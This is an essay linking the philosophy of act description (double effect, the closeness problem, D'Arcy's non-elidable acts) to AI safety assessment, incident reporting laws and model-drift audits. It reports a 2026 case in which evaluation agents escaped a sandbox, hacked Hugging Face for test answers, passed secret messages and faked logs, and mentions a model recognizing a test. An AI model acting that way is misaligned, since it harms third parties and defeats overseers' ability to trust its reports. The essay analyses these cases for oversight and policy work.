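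Timmons looks for the missing descriptions in another of Kant's formulas, which forbids treating humanity, in oneself or anyone else, merely as a means. Kant used this formula to derive duties concerning lying, servility, malice and other kinds of conduct. On Timmons's proposal, if an act is a lie, the maxim we test has to describe it as one, even if the liar sincerely thinks of it as something else. Being a lie always counts against an act, though Timmons thinks it need not always be decisive.

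A judge could write down this list before hearing about any particular act. But the list comes from a moral theory, so people who reject the theory may reject the list. Timmons doesn't think we can avoid this. He quotes R. M. Hare's remark that when we decide which features are morally relevant, "we are already in the moral business".

Starting from a moral theory is still different from starting from the verdict one wants. A judge can adopt a list of morally relevant features and later find that it makes a friend's conduct look worse. The judge is principled, in the sense that matters here, only if they keep the list anyway.

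Applying even a fixed list takes judgment. In *Modern Moral Philosophy*, Anscombe describes a grocer who has potatoes carted to her house and left there. Normally, that is enough for him to have supplied her with potatoes. If she ordered them and he sent a bill, she owes him money, and if she dodges the bill, she may be a "bilker", a kind of dishonest person. But any of these conclusions could be wrong in exceptional circumstances. For example, she may owe nothing if the delivery was a scene in a film. Anscombe thought nobody could list all such exceptions in advance, because one can always imagine a further circumstance that changes how we should understand the others.

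### Intended and foreseen harm

The doctrine of double effect also gives weight to the agent's own description. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good even when causing the same harm as a means to that good would not be. People usually trace the idea to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that a man may use necessary force to save his own life even if his attacker dies, provided he doesn't intend the death.

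One traditional version of the doctrine of double effect has four conditions. The act must be good or at least indifferent in itself. The agent must not will the bad effect. The bad effect must not be the means to the good one. The good effect must be important enough to compensate for the bad one. Because of the last condition, a doctor can't justify giving a lethal dose of morphine for kidney stones by saying that the death was only a side effect.

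The standard example compares two bomber pilots. A *terror bomber* kills civilians to break the enemy's will to fight. A *tactical bomber* attacks a military target and foresees that civilians nearby will die. Even if both are equally certain to kill the same number of civilians, under the doctrine the terror bomber acts wrongly, but the tactical bomber might not.

Both pilots knowingly kill civilians, but "killing civilians" answers Anscombe's question "Why?" only for the terror bomber, who drops the bombs to kill civilians and thereby end the war. The tactical bomber drops the bombs to destroy the factory. The doctrine therefore gives a reason to prefer one of several true descriptions when asking what an agent intended.

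Not everyone thinks that intention affects what people are allowed to do. McMahan (2009) writes that most moral philosophers once agreed that it did, but the consensus had dissolved over the previous four decades. Some of the disagreement is about whether only consequences matter. But even people who accept the doctrine have trouble saying which harms an agent intends.

### When the harm drops out

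Philippa Foot illustrated the problem with a story about cave explorers who let a fat man lead them out. He gets stuck in the mouth of the cave, trapping the others as flood water rises. Suppose they blow him up with a stick of dynamite and then say that they never intended to kill him, only to blast him out of the way. Foot thought defenders of double effect would be right to reject this excuse but would have considerable difficulty explaining where to draw the line.

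Jonathan Bennett's *Morality and Consequences* (1980) gives the terror bomber a similar excuse, which *Quinn on Double Effect* (Fischer, Ravizza and Copp, 1993) discusses. Bennett argues that the bomber needs the civilians only to *seem* dead until the war ends. If they miraculously came back to life afterward, her plan would have worked just as well. She can therefore say that she intended their apparent deaths and merely foresaw their real ones.

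*Plans and their Accomplishment* adds the case of a killer who agrees to sneak into a zoo at night and shoot the first mammal he sees, which turns out to be the zookeeper. The killer argues that he intended to kill a mammal, not a human being, because he did not care which kind of mammal it was.

These excuses are harder to dismiss than the borrower's parrot, because they may accurately describe the agents' reasons. The bomber would still have her reason if the bombs only made the civilians look dead, so the check that removed the parrot from the borrower's maxim also removes the deaths from her intention. McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, says that if we understand an intended means this narrowly, the traditional doctrine "becomes limitlessly permissive".

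The usual solution is to count an effect as intended if it is close enough to what the agent intends. On this view, the explorers intended the fat man's death because it is so close to his being blown up. But closeness is hard to define. If it means that an effect is practically certain to follow, then the tactical bomber also intends the civilian deaths, since bombing the factory is practically certain to cause them. Stuchlik (2021), in *The Closeness Problem*, explains that without a criterion of closeness there is almost no situation in which an agent must intend harm, but that a suitable criterion has proved extremely difficult to find.

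Delaney's *Two Cheers for "Closeness"* examines how far the ordinary concept of intention can help. Most people would say that the explorers meant to kill the fat man, but Knobe's experiments suggest that disapproval makes people readier to call a result intentional. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who diverts a runaway trolley onto a track where it will kill one worker. We may be more inclined to say that he intended the death if he was sparing a rare wildflower than if he was saving five people, although the death is no more useful to him in one case than in the other. A judge who relies on ordinary talk about intention may therefore be relying on a moral judgment already made. FitzPatrick's *The Intend/Foresee Distinction and the Problem of "Closeness"* (2006) reports a similar complaint from Bennett and others that people apply the distinction arbitrarily.

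Warren Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, tried to do without closeness by distinguishing *direct* from *indirect* harmful agency. Agency is direct when someone deliberately involves the victims in something to further a purpose through their involvement, and involving them contributes to their harm. The terror bomber's agency is direct because her plan works through what the bombs do to the civilians, whether she needs them dead or only apparently dead. The tactical bomber's agency is indirect because the civilians have no part in his plan. Quinn holds that direct agency is harder to justify than indirect agency, though not always wrong, because the agent treats people as available for the agent's purposes.

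Fischer and colleagues object with a case set in a library. Jack wants to ask Mary for a date without Sam watching, so he makes up a story about music to get Sam to go to a coffeehouse. A drunk driver kills Sam on the way. Jack deliberately involved Sam in something to further his own purpose, and Sam died as a result, so Jack's agency seems direct. But Jack only told a petty lie, and his conduct is nothing like terror bombing.

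Quinn could require that the harm come from precisely the aspect of Sam's involvement that served Jack's purpose. Jack needed Sam out of the library but didn't need him on the road, so Jack's agency would then be indirect. But the terror bomber only needed the civilians to look dead, so her agency would arguably be indirect too. We would again need to know how close the harm has to be to what the agent wanted.

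Luck causes a further problem for Quinn's definition. Suppose a terror bomber aims at a school but hits a hospital, which terrifies the enemy just as well. She had no plans for the patients, and what she intended for the schoolchildren did not harm the patients. Her agency is therefore indirect under the definition, though she is the sort of person the doctrine is supposed to condemn.

Quinn's version can also be too strict. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to shield others deliberately uses his own body, so his act counts as direct agency. Defenders of double effect usually treat his death as a side effect, which helps to explain why his sacrifice differs from suicide, but they would need another explanation under Quinn's distinction. Reibetanz (1998), in *A problem for the doctrine of double effect*, similarly argues that Quinn's reason for condemning direct agency would condemn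 some acts that seem permissible.

None of these repairs is generally accepted. *Will the Real Closeness Problem Please Stand Up?* argues that the strongest version of the objection may be a dilemma built from two earlier versions, and that nobody has yet solved it.

### D'Arcy's sheriff

In *Human Acts* (1963), Eric D'Arcy, a philosopher at the University of Melbourne, asked which facts a description may leave out, instead of looking for the agent's description. He borrowed a case from J. J. C. Smart, set during racial conflict in Arkansas in 1956. A white mob believes that a Black man has committed a crime but doesn't know which man, so it plans to lynch five Black men chosen at random. To prevent this, the sheriff frames an innocent Black man, has him convicted and sentenced to death, and shoots him.

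D'Arcy gave twelve descriptions of what the sheriff did at the end. The narrowest is that he tensed his forefinger. The next few add what then happened in the gun, up to the bullet leaving it. Wider ones include the victim, whom the sheriff shot and killed. The eleventh is that he committed judicial murder, and the twelfth is that he saved four lives.

None of these descriptions is false. The last gives the net saving, since one man dies instead of five. D'Arcy had no objection to most uses of the accordion effect, but he held that, except in special contexts, we may not describe certain acts only by their consequences if that conceals what the person did. "He saved four lives" is unacceptable by itself because it conceals a killing, while "He saved four lives by killing an innocent man" is acceptable.

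His examples of such *non-elidable* acts include killing, maiming, torturing, slandering and deceiving people, deserting a friend, breaking a promise or a confidence, and stealing something precious. He also included risking one's own life or health, so not every act on the list is a wrong. D'Arcy singled out these acts because they matter so much to human life that nobody can make a sound moral judgment without taking them into account, and a killing is still a killing even if it is justified.

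Under D'Arcy's rule, the explorers and the terror bomber can say what they like about their intentions, but the description of what they did has to include killing. The same is true of the tactical bomber, so the rule doesn't distinguish between the two pilots and can't replace the doctrine of double effect.

The rule also addresses one defense of Truman. Imperial recounts in *Rethinking Metaethics With G. E. M. Anscombe* that Anscombe's opponents said the atomic bombings had ended the war and probably saved more lives than they cost. Under D'Arcy's rule, they could argue this only if they also said that Truman had people killed. But the rule as D'Arcy stated it only forbids hiding an act behind its *consequences*, so it permits "he signed a piece of paper", just as it permits "he tensed his forefinger". D'Arcy recognized that we should normally describe the finger movement as part of the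 shooting, but requiring this takes a separate rule against descriptions that are too narrow.

The rule also doesn't prevent exaggeration. In Feinberg's example of the man startled by an opening door, "Jones killed Smith" conceals nothing on D'Arcy's list. Atwell objected that it suggests Jones did something wrong, could have avoided it, and has to defend himself. A judge who wanted to condemn Jones could follow D'Arcy's rule and still mislead people. Adding "by accidentally startling him" would correct the impression.

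Joseph Margolis objected to the list itself. He imagined a society in which the only way to succeed to the throne is to murder the king. He argued that we could reasonably describe the killer there as having established his title to the throne, without mentioning the killing. If so, whether an act is non-elidable depends on a society's practices, and D'Arcy was wrong to think that human nature makes certain categories of act morally relevant everywhere.

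We can grant that the list might change and still use it. The word "bachelor" could have meant something else, but that is no reason to doubt that bachelors are unmarried. Similarly, the possibility of a society in which killing hardly matters doesn't show that killing hardly matters in ours. Margolis's example also doesn't clearly describe such a society. The killing makes the new king's title valid, so anyone checking the title would have to ask about the killing.

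Still, this reply makes the list depend partly on what people regard as important, and people disagree about that. Most would include killing and torture, but people would disagree more about D'Arcy's example of seriously offending someone. They could also disagree about wording, because D'Arcy's rule permits both "he killed a man" and "he committed judicial murder". Both descriptions reveal the killing, but the second comes close to condemning it.

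### Choosing before the verdict

A proposal does well if two judges who apply it honestly would have to start from the same description of the sheriff's action, even if one hopes to clear him and the other hopes to convict him.

| Proposal | What the sheriff's description has to include | Would both judges start from it? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own principle | Whatever principle he acted on | Only if they agree about what was in his mind |
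| Rules of moral salience | What moral training teaches people to notice | Only if they have learned to notice the same things |
| Kant's list of duties | Deception, because he framed the man | Yes, if both accept the list |
| Intention, narrowly understood | Making the mob believe that the culprit is dead | Yes, but the killing drops out |
| Intention, with closeness | Killing, if the death is close enough to his aim | No, without a criterion of closeness |
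| Direct agency | Using the man to calm the mob | Probably, though hard cases bring closeness back |
| Non-elidable acts | Killing and deceiving | Yes, if both accept the list |

The row for rules of moral salience is especially troubling here. In a segregated town, the sheriff and both judges might have learned to pay less attention to a Black man's death than to a white man's. They would then agree on a description, but their agreement would not be evidence that the description was good.

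The narrow view of intention also shows that a good rule must keep the facts people need to judge the act, as well as fix the description in advance. A rule that judges always use the shortest true description would fix it in advance, but if a sheriff fired his gun, they would consider only whether he may tense his forefinger.

D'Arcy's rule does best on both counts, largely because it doesn't select one correct description or determine the verdict. The two judges could both accept "he killed an innocent man to stop a mob from killing five" and still disagree about whether he should have done it. Anscombe would have called it murder, while a utilitarian might defend it. But neither judge could win the argument by leaving out the killing or the lives saved, provided saving a life is also on the list. D'Arcy's examples don't include it, so the judges would have to add it before hearing the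 case.

The judges would also have to consider omissions. If the sheriff had stayed at home, the mob would have killed five men, but D'Arcy's examples might not cover his inaction. Deserting a friend or an ally comes closest, but the men may have been neither. If the list contains only things that people do, a sheriff who does nothing will look better than he should. Adding "leaving people to die when one has a duty to protect them" would correct this, but the judges would need to agree on what a sheriff's duties are.

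## Which descriptions should a safety assessment use?

The two judges in the sheriff's case needed to agree on a list of descriptions before hearing it. Lawmakers who regulate AI have had to write such lists, because a company can't report an "incident" or a "modification" until somebody has defined the term. An assessor can start from these legal definitions, though a hacking incident in 2026 showed how much they can miss.

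### What California counts as an incident

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Their developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law, which the database AGORA reproduces as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds:

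1. Someone gets unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), changes them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm. Such a risk involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.
3. A loss of control over a model causes death or bodily injury.
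4. A model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to elicit it doesn't count.

The first three are wide descriptions, which don't apply until something has gone badly wrong. The fourth names a kind of conduct, deceiving, which is on D'Arcy's list of acts that nobody may conceal by describing only their consequences. But the lawmakers added a condition about risk, so a model could deceive its developer without causing a reportable incident.

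The lawmakers also avoided deciding whether models intend anything. One of the catastrophic risks they define involves unsupervised conduct by a model that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human". Murder and theft usually require a certain state of mind, so whoever applies the test still has to decide what the imagined human knew and wanted.

An incident in the summer of 2026 tested the definition. OpenAI was evaluating how well agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model could hack. It had switched off some safeguards and confined the agents to a sandbox, an environment without internet access. The agents escaped through a previously unknown software flaw and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test.

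An official from the Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why the hack might not meet it. Nobody died or was injured, and the monetary harm was limited, so only the fourth kind of incident could apply. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, or they may just have used every available means to solve the task. New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same way, so the same doubt arises under their laws.

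Later evidence made "deceptive" a better description. Mission Local, citing a late-August report by the research groups METR and Redwood Research, says the agents left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs. The state would still have to show that the deception demonstrated a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena object that officials often can't judge whether such conditions are met without the information a report is supposed to provide. They would require short reports of events that are unexpected, indicate advanced abilities in areas such as biology and hacking, or reveal failures of safety and security.

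California may widen its definition. A press release from California's governor, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), announced recommendations in November to expand incident reporting, set baseline standards and let the state order an emergency shutdown. The recommendations are not yet law. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and others, also concludes that California needs to get the government enough information about serious incidents. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* that OpenAI wants a stronger law too.

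### Intended purposes and planned changes

The European Union's AI Act relies more on the provider's own description of a system. *Article 3*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions in the documentation. It defines the system's performance as its ability to achieve that purpose.

Suppose the provider describes the health assistant's purpose as "answering questions about medicines". Then the update greatly improves its performance, because the assistant answers 80% of questions instead of 10%. If the purpose is instead "helping people take medicines safely", we can't tell whether performance has improved without knowing how many users come to harm.

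The Act separately defines a "substantial modification". According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, this is a change made after a system goes on the market or into service that was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment". The change must also affect the system's compliance with the rules for high-risk systems or modify its intended purpose. A large change is therefore not "substantial" in this sense if the provider planned it and had it assessed, though a smaller, unplanned one may be.

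In July 2026, the EU amended the Act and postponed many duties for high-risk systems (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). Leaseurope gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for systems embedded in products. The second group includes medical devices, according to the National Law Review, so a health assistant could belong to either group or neither, depending on what its provider built it for.

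Makers of medical devices can also submit a *predetermined change control plan* to the US Food and Drug Administration. The plan describes the modifications the maker expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the agency authorizes the plan, the maker can carry out those modifications without a new submission for each one.

If the health assistant were such a device, its maker might state in the plan that a later version will answer more drug questions, provided that users come to harm no more often than before. The agency would let the narrow description change but require the wide one to stay true. Before seeing any results, the maker would also have said which description mattered.

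### What developers report

The safety frameworks that SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow rely heavily on thresholds for what a model *could* do. For example, OpenAI said in August 2026 that its forthcoming model Astra had reached a critical threshold because it might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. Fortune (2026) reported that the company paused some internal work on Astra until it had stronger security controls. A model can cross such a threshold without any change in its values.

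A framework could also set limits on what a model does in tests. Suppose the health assistant's developer tests an update before release and finds that the new version has started booking pharmacy appointments, although it has permission only to answer questions. The developer could hold back the update without waiting for anyone to be harmed.

"It acts outside its authorized tasks" is a useful description because an assessor can check it by comparing a list of permissions with a log of actions. But it doesn't explain why the model acted that way. The model might have misread its permissions, forgotten them during a long task, or given them too little weight.

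Kaplan mentions a case, recorded in a 2026 Anthropic document, in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognize the test. The evaluator might have had many true descriptions of the model's answers without knowing which would also be true of its answers outside the test.

### When the model changes but its name doesn't

Even a well-chosen description can become outdated. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had language models decide whether to invest in fictional startups and how much. The founders differed only in gender, origin and university. Facchini sent 248,400 requests to models from five providers over 13 months.

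One model, GPT-4.1, was still available under the same dated name a year later. It still gave more money to founders from elite universities, but the difference had shrunk from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations. A premium for founders with French names had fallen from 0.30 to roughly zero. A joint test of nine such effects showed that the pattern had changed significantly (p = 0.005), although no single effect passed the strictest test. When Facchini repeated the audit five weeks later, most effects had changed much less than over the year.

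Facchini can't tell whether OpenAI had replaced the model or only changed how it ran, and the 2025 responses included no record of which model had produced them. Kaplan cites a study that found a larger change. Researchers tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, using a model name that OpenAI can reassign to updated versions. In long conversations, the balance of harmful to helpful behavior had reversed by the second test.

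Providers don't always leave the old model running. In October 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. It disclosed the change in a changelog but not in the responses. Facchini found no contract that guaranteed a stable model. In the two cases where she could compare promised notice with actual notice, the providers had promised six months and gave three.

DeepSeek's change is the most useful for choosing descriptions. Here, Facchini compared an older model with its successor:

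| Advantage of founders from elite universities | DeepSeek V3.1, September 2025 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting any money | 7 points higher | 33 points higher |
| Average amount, among founders who got money | €30,435 more | €9,403 more |
| Average amount, among all founders | €31,421 more | €75,055 more |

An auditor who looked only at funded founders would find that the advantage of elite founders had shrunk by more than two-thirds, but among all founders it had more than doubled. The newer model had mostly stopped giving elite founders larger sums and started funding them much more often. "It favors founders from elite universities" was true of both models, although one narrower description suggested that the preference was fading.

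Facchini recommends repeating an audit whenever a provider changes a model, instead of once a year, and labeling every response with the version that produced it. An assessor testing the health assistant's caution would need the same label to know which version the test had measured.

### Picking a description afterward

A developer that already knows the results can search for a description that makes them look good. Suppose there are ten ways to measure an assistant's caution, and each has a one in ten chance of showing a clear improvement when nothing has improved. If these chances are independent, there is about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) that at least one measure will show a clear improvement. The developer can then publish that result without saying anything false.

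A developer can also choose how to describe an incident after it happens. According to a footnote in a California State Assembly hearing paper, OpenAI titled its announcement of the hack "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation". The title accurately says that the two companies worked together, but it omits that one company's agents had attacked the other. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, described the same event to Fortune (2026) as an unintended loss of control that caused real harm. D'Arcy's rule would allow either description only if it also mentioned the attack.

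An assessor who works from a model's own summary of events lets the model choose the description, and it may choose the flattering one. If asked whether it is still cautious, the new health assistant could truthfully reply, without trying to mislead anyone, that it sends every user to a pharmacist. Kaplan's more basic objection to relying on a model's description of itself is that the parameters that may have drifted also produce the description. The agents in the Hugging Face attack went further and faked parts of their logs.

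If a developer writes its descriptions down before a change, it can't search through the results for a good one, but it can still choose a flattering description at the start. Under SB 53, for example, a large developer sets its own criteria for when a model is "substantially modified" enough to need a new public report, and has to explain them in its framework. It can also revise the framework, but has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, which makes it harder to change a definition quietly.

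Vague wording also leaves room for choice. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported the group's argument that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rules before the release. Intelligibberish's *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* (2026) quotes Nathan Calvin, of the policy group Encode, as saying that OpenAI seemed to be calling the criteria ambiguous instead of admitting that it hadn't followed its plan. Worked examples would reduce this problem, because a general rule is harder to reinterpret later if the framework includes, say, 50 sample transcripts with the verdict each should receive.

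Fixed descriptions also encourage developers to train for them, for instance by making the system add a referral to every reply. An outside assessor could keep some of the descriptions secret until after the update, and deposit a dated copy with a third party to show that the descriptions hadn't changed.

Sometimes it is right to depart from the analysis plan. Before collecting data for the last part of her study, Facchini planned to measure amounts only among founders who got money. That measure can hide a preference that affects who gets funded, as the results for DeepSeek's models show. She later analyzed the amounts for all founders as well, disclosed the departure and reported both results, so readers can see what difference the new description made. Under each measure, the preference for elite founders passed the stricter statistical test in 33 of 36 combinations of model and startup,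 though not the same 33.

### Five policies

The first policy is to judge a change by its consequences. The first three kinds of incident in SB 53 come close to this, and utilitarians judge human acts in a similar way, but using consequences to decide whether an AI system has kept a value extrapolates from both. The policy is attractive because users care more about whether they come to harm than about how the assistant words its replies. But consequences can arrive late and depend on other things, such as whether a good drug website exists. An assessor can deal with much of this by randomly assigning users to the old and new versions over the same period. Such a comparison still won't reveal a system that deceives its developer but hasn't yet hurt anybody.

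Those cases favor a policy of always reporting certain kinds of act. D'Arcy held a version of this view about people, and the fourth kind of incident in SB 53 applies a narrower version to AI. An assessor can often find such acts in transcripts and logs before they do any damage. But words like "deceive" imply an intention, and Arnold and Llerena point out that deception is hard to define when it depends on what an AI agent intended. For reporting, it may be enough to list acts that can be identified without judging intention, such as altering a log or using a password without permission. Some reports will turn out to be about innocent mistakes, which is tolerable if a report takes little effort. The policy will also miss changes that involve no listed act, including most changes in how often an assistant refuses.

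Neither policy would detect the version of the health assistant that declines the same questions as before but now does so to avoid lawsuits. To detect this change, the assessor needs the system's own *operative description*, under which it has a reason to produce its outputs. O'Neill gave a similar role to the agent's own principle when applying Kant's test to people, and an assessor could use Ward and colleagues' guarantees to look for such a description in AI. Neither O'Neill nor Ward and colleagues proposed it as the standard for a safety assessment. The operative description should give the best predictions about new situations, but it is the hardest to establish, because a system may recognize a test or have no stable reason at all. Judging behavior by this description alone would also excuse too much, because an agent's exact aim can leave out harm that the agent chose to do, as the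 closeness problem shows. It is safer to use the operative description to explain and predict behavior, and to judge the behavior by other descriptions too.

The fourth policy, which the FDA's plans follow, is to use only descriptions fixed before the change. Kaplan likewise defined the possible answers, and which of them counted as aligned, for each set of test questions. Fixing descriptions in advance helps restrain an assessor who has already heard whether the outcome was good, since knowing the outcome can influence how people describe an act. The main objection is that nobody can foresee everything that will matter. As Anscombe pointed out in her grocer example, a new circumstance can always change what a familiar act amounts to. The assessor should therefore be free to add descriptions later, as long as they keep the original ones in the report and label each new one with when and why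 it was added.

Fixing descriptions in advance can also make an assessment too easy. Kaplan reviewed each test question to ensure that no reasonable reviewer would dispute the aligned answer. That is sensible when checking whether a measuring instrument works, but it excludes cases where reasonable people disagree, such as whether an assistant should answer drug questions.

The last policy is to use several descriptions at once and report where they disagree. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a partial precedent. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), incident reports under the code must cover the harm, the chain of events, the model's involvement and the root cause. Applying this idea to value drift is an inference, but disagreements between descriptions can be informative. If refusals and harms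 both fall, the assistant may have found a better way to protect people. If harms rise as refusals fall, the assessor should find out whether the assistant is mistaken about the danger or gives less weight to users' safety.

A critic could reply that reporting results under every description lets the assessor avoid making a decision, and that with enough descriptions some will disagree by chance. The developer could also put the description it prefers in the headline. These are good reasons to keep the list short, correct the statistics for the number of comparisons, and decide beforehand what each kind of disagreement will lead to. With those restrictions, reporting several descriptions seems the best of the five policies, partly because it can include the other four. An assessor could write down a measure of harm and a list of reportable acts before the update, then test the system's operative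 description if the results conflict.

For the health assistant, the policies would work like this:

| Policy | What the assessor checks | Verdict on the update |
|---|---|---|
| Consequences | How often users of each version come to harm under the same conditions | Persistence if harms fall from 28 to 14 per 1,000 questions, abandonment if they rise from 5.5 to 9 |
| Kinds of act | Whether the new version deceives anyone or does anything else on the list | None, if it only answers more questions |
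| Operative description | Whether evidence about danger to users changes each version's replies | Persistence if both respond to danger in the same way, abandonment if only the old one does |
| Fixed beforehand | Whatever the assessor wrote down before the update | Abandonment for "declines risky questions", but it depends on the harm rates for "keeps users safe" |
| Several at once | Refusals, harms and listed acts, then reasons if these conflict | A report that refusals fell sharply, with the harm figures beside it |

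If the operative test shows that the old version only avoided the topic, then the assistant did not abandon a concern for users, because it never had one. This is true whether or not the harm rate changed.

### Two ways to be wrong

An assessor can say that a system has kept a value it has dropped (a *miss*) or that it has dropped a value it has kept (a *false alarm*). Some descriptions make misses more likely, and others make false alarms more likely, so the better choice depends partly on how much harm each mistake would do.

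Suppose that 10 of 100 updates drop a value. An assessor who flags every large fall in refusals catches 9 of the 10, but also flags 30 of the 90 harmless updates. An assessor who waits for harm to rise catches 5 and flags 5 harmless updates. If each false alarm counts as 1 and a miss is 20 times as bad, the first method's errors total 20 + 30 = 50 and the second's total 100 + 5 = 105, so the first is better. If a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm, the totals are 32 and 15, so the second is better. The methods are equally good when a miss is 6.25 times as bad as a false alarm.

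For a model that can hack other companies, a miss would probably do far more harm than a false alarm. But a false alarm about the health assistant could also hurt people, if it leads the developer to cancel an update that would have protected them. If 3% of the people turned away come to harm, canceling the update leads to 14 more harms per 1,000 questions than releasing it. If only 0.5% do, releasing it leads to 3.5 more than canceling it. If these are the only two possibilities, the assessor should block the update only when the 0.5% rate has a probability above 14 / (14 + 3.5), or 80%.

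That calculation counts only harms from drug questions. Suppose that, in the second case, the assistant has also become careless about other subjects, which adds 50 harms for every 1,000 drug questions. Releasing the update would then add 53.5 harms instead of 3.5, and the assessor should block it if the probability of that case is above about 21%. It therefore matters whether an update gave the assistant a false belief about drug websites, which may do little damage elsewhere, or reduced the weight it gives to users' safety.

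A flag doesn't have to block an update. The developer could give the new version to a small random group of users while the assessor investigates, which would limit the harm from either mistake. By the usual statistical standards, a trial with about 1,600 questions for each version has an 80% chance of detecting a fall in harms from 28 to 14 per 1,000, but only about a 22% chance of detecting a rise from 5.5 to 9. Raising that second chance to 80% would take about 9,200 questions per version. A developer that stopped after 1,600 would therefore be much more likely to detect the improvement than the increase in harm.
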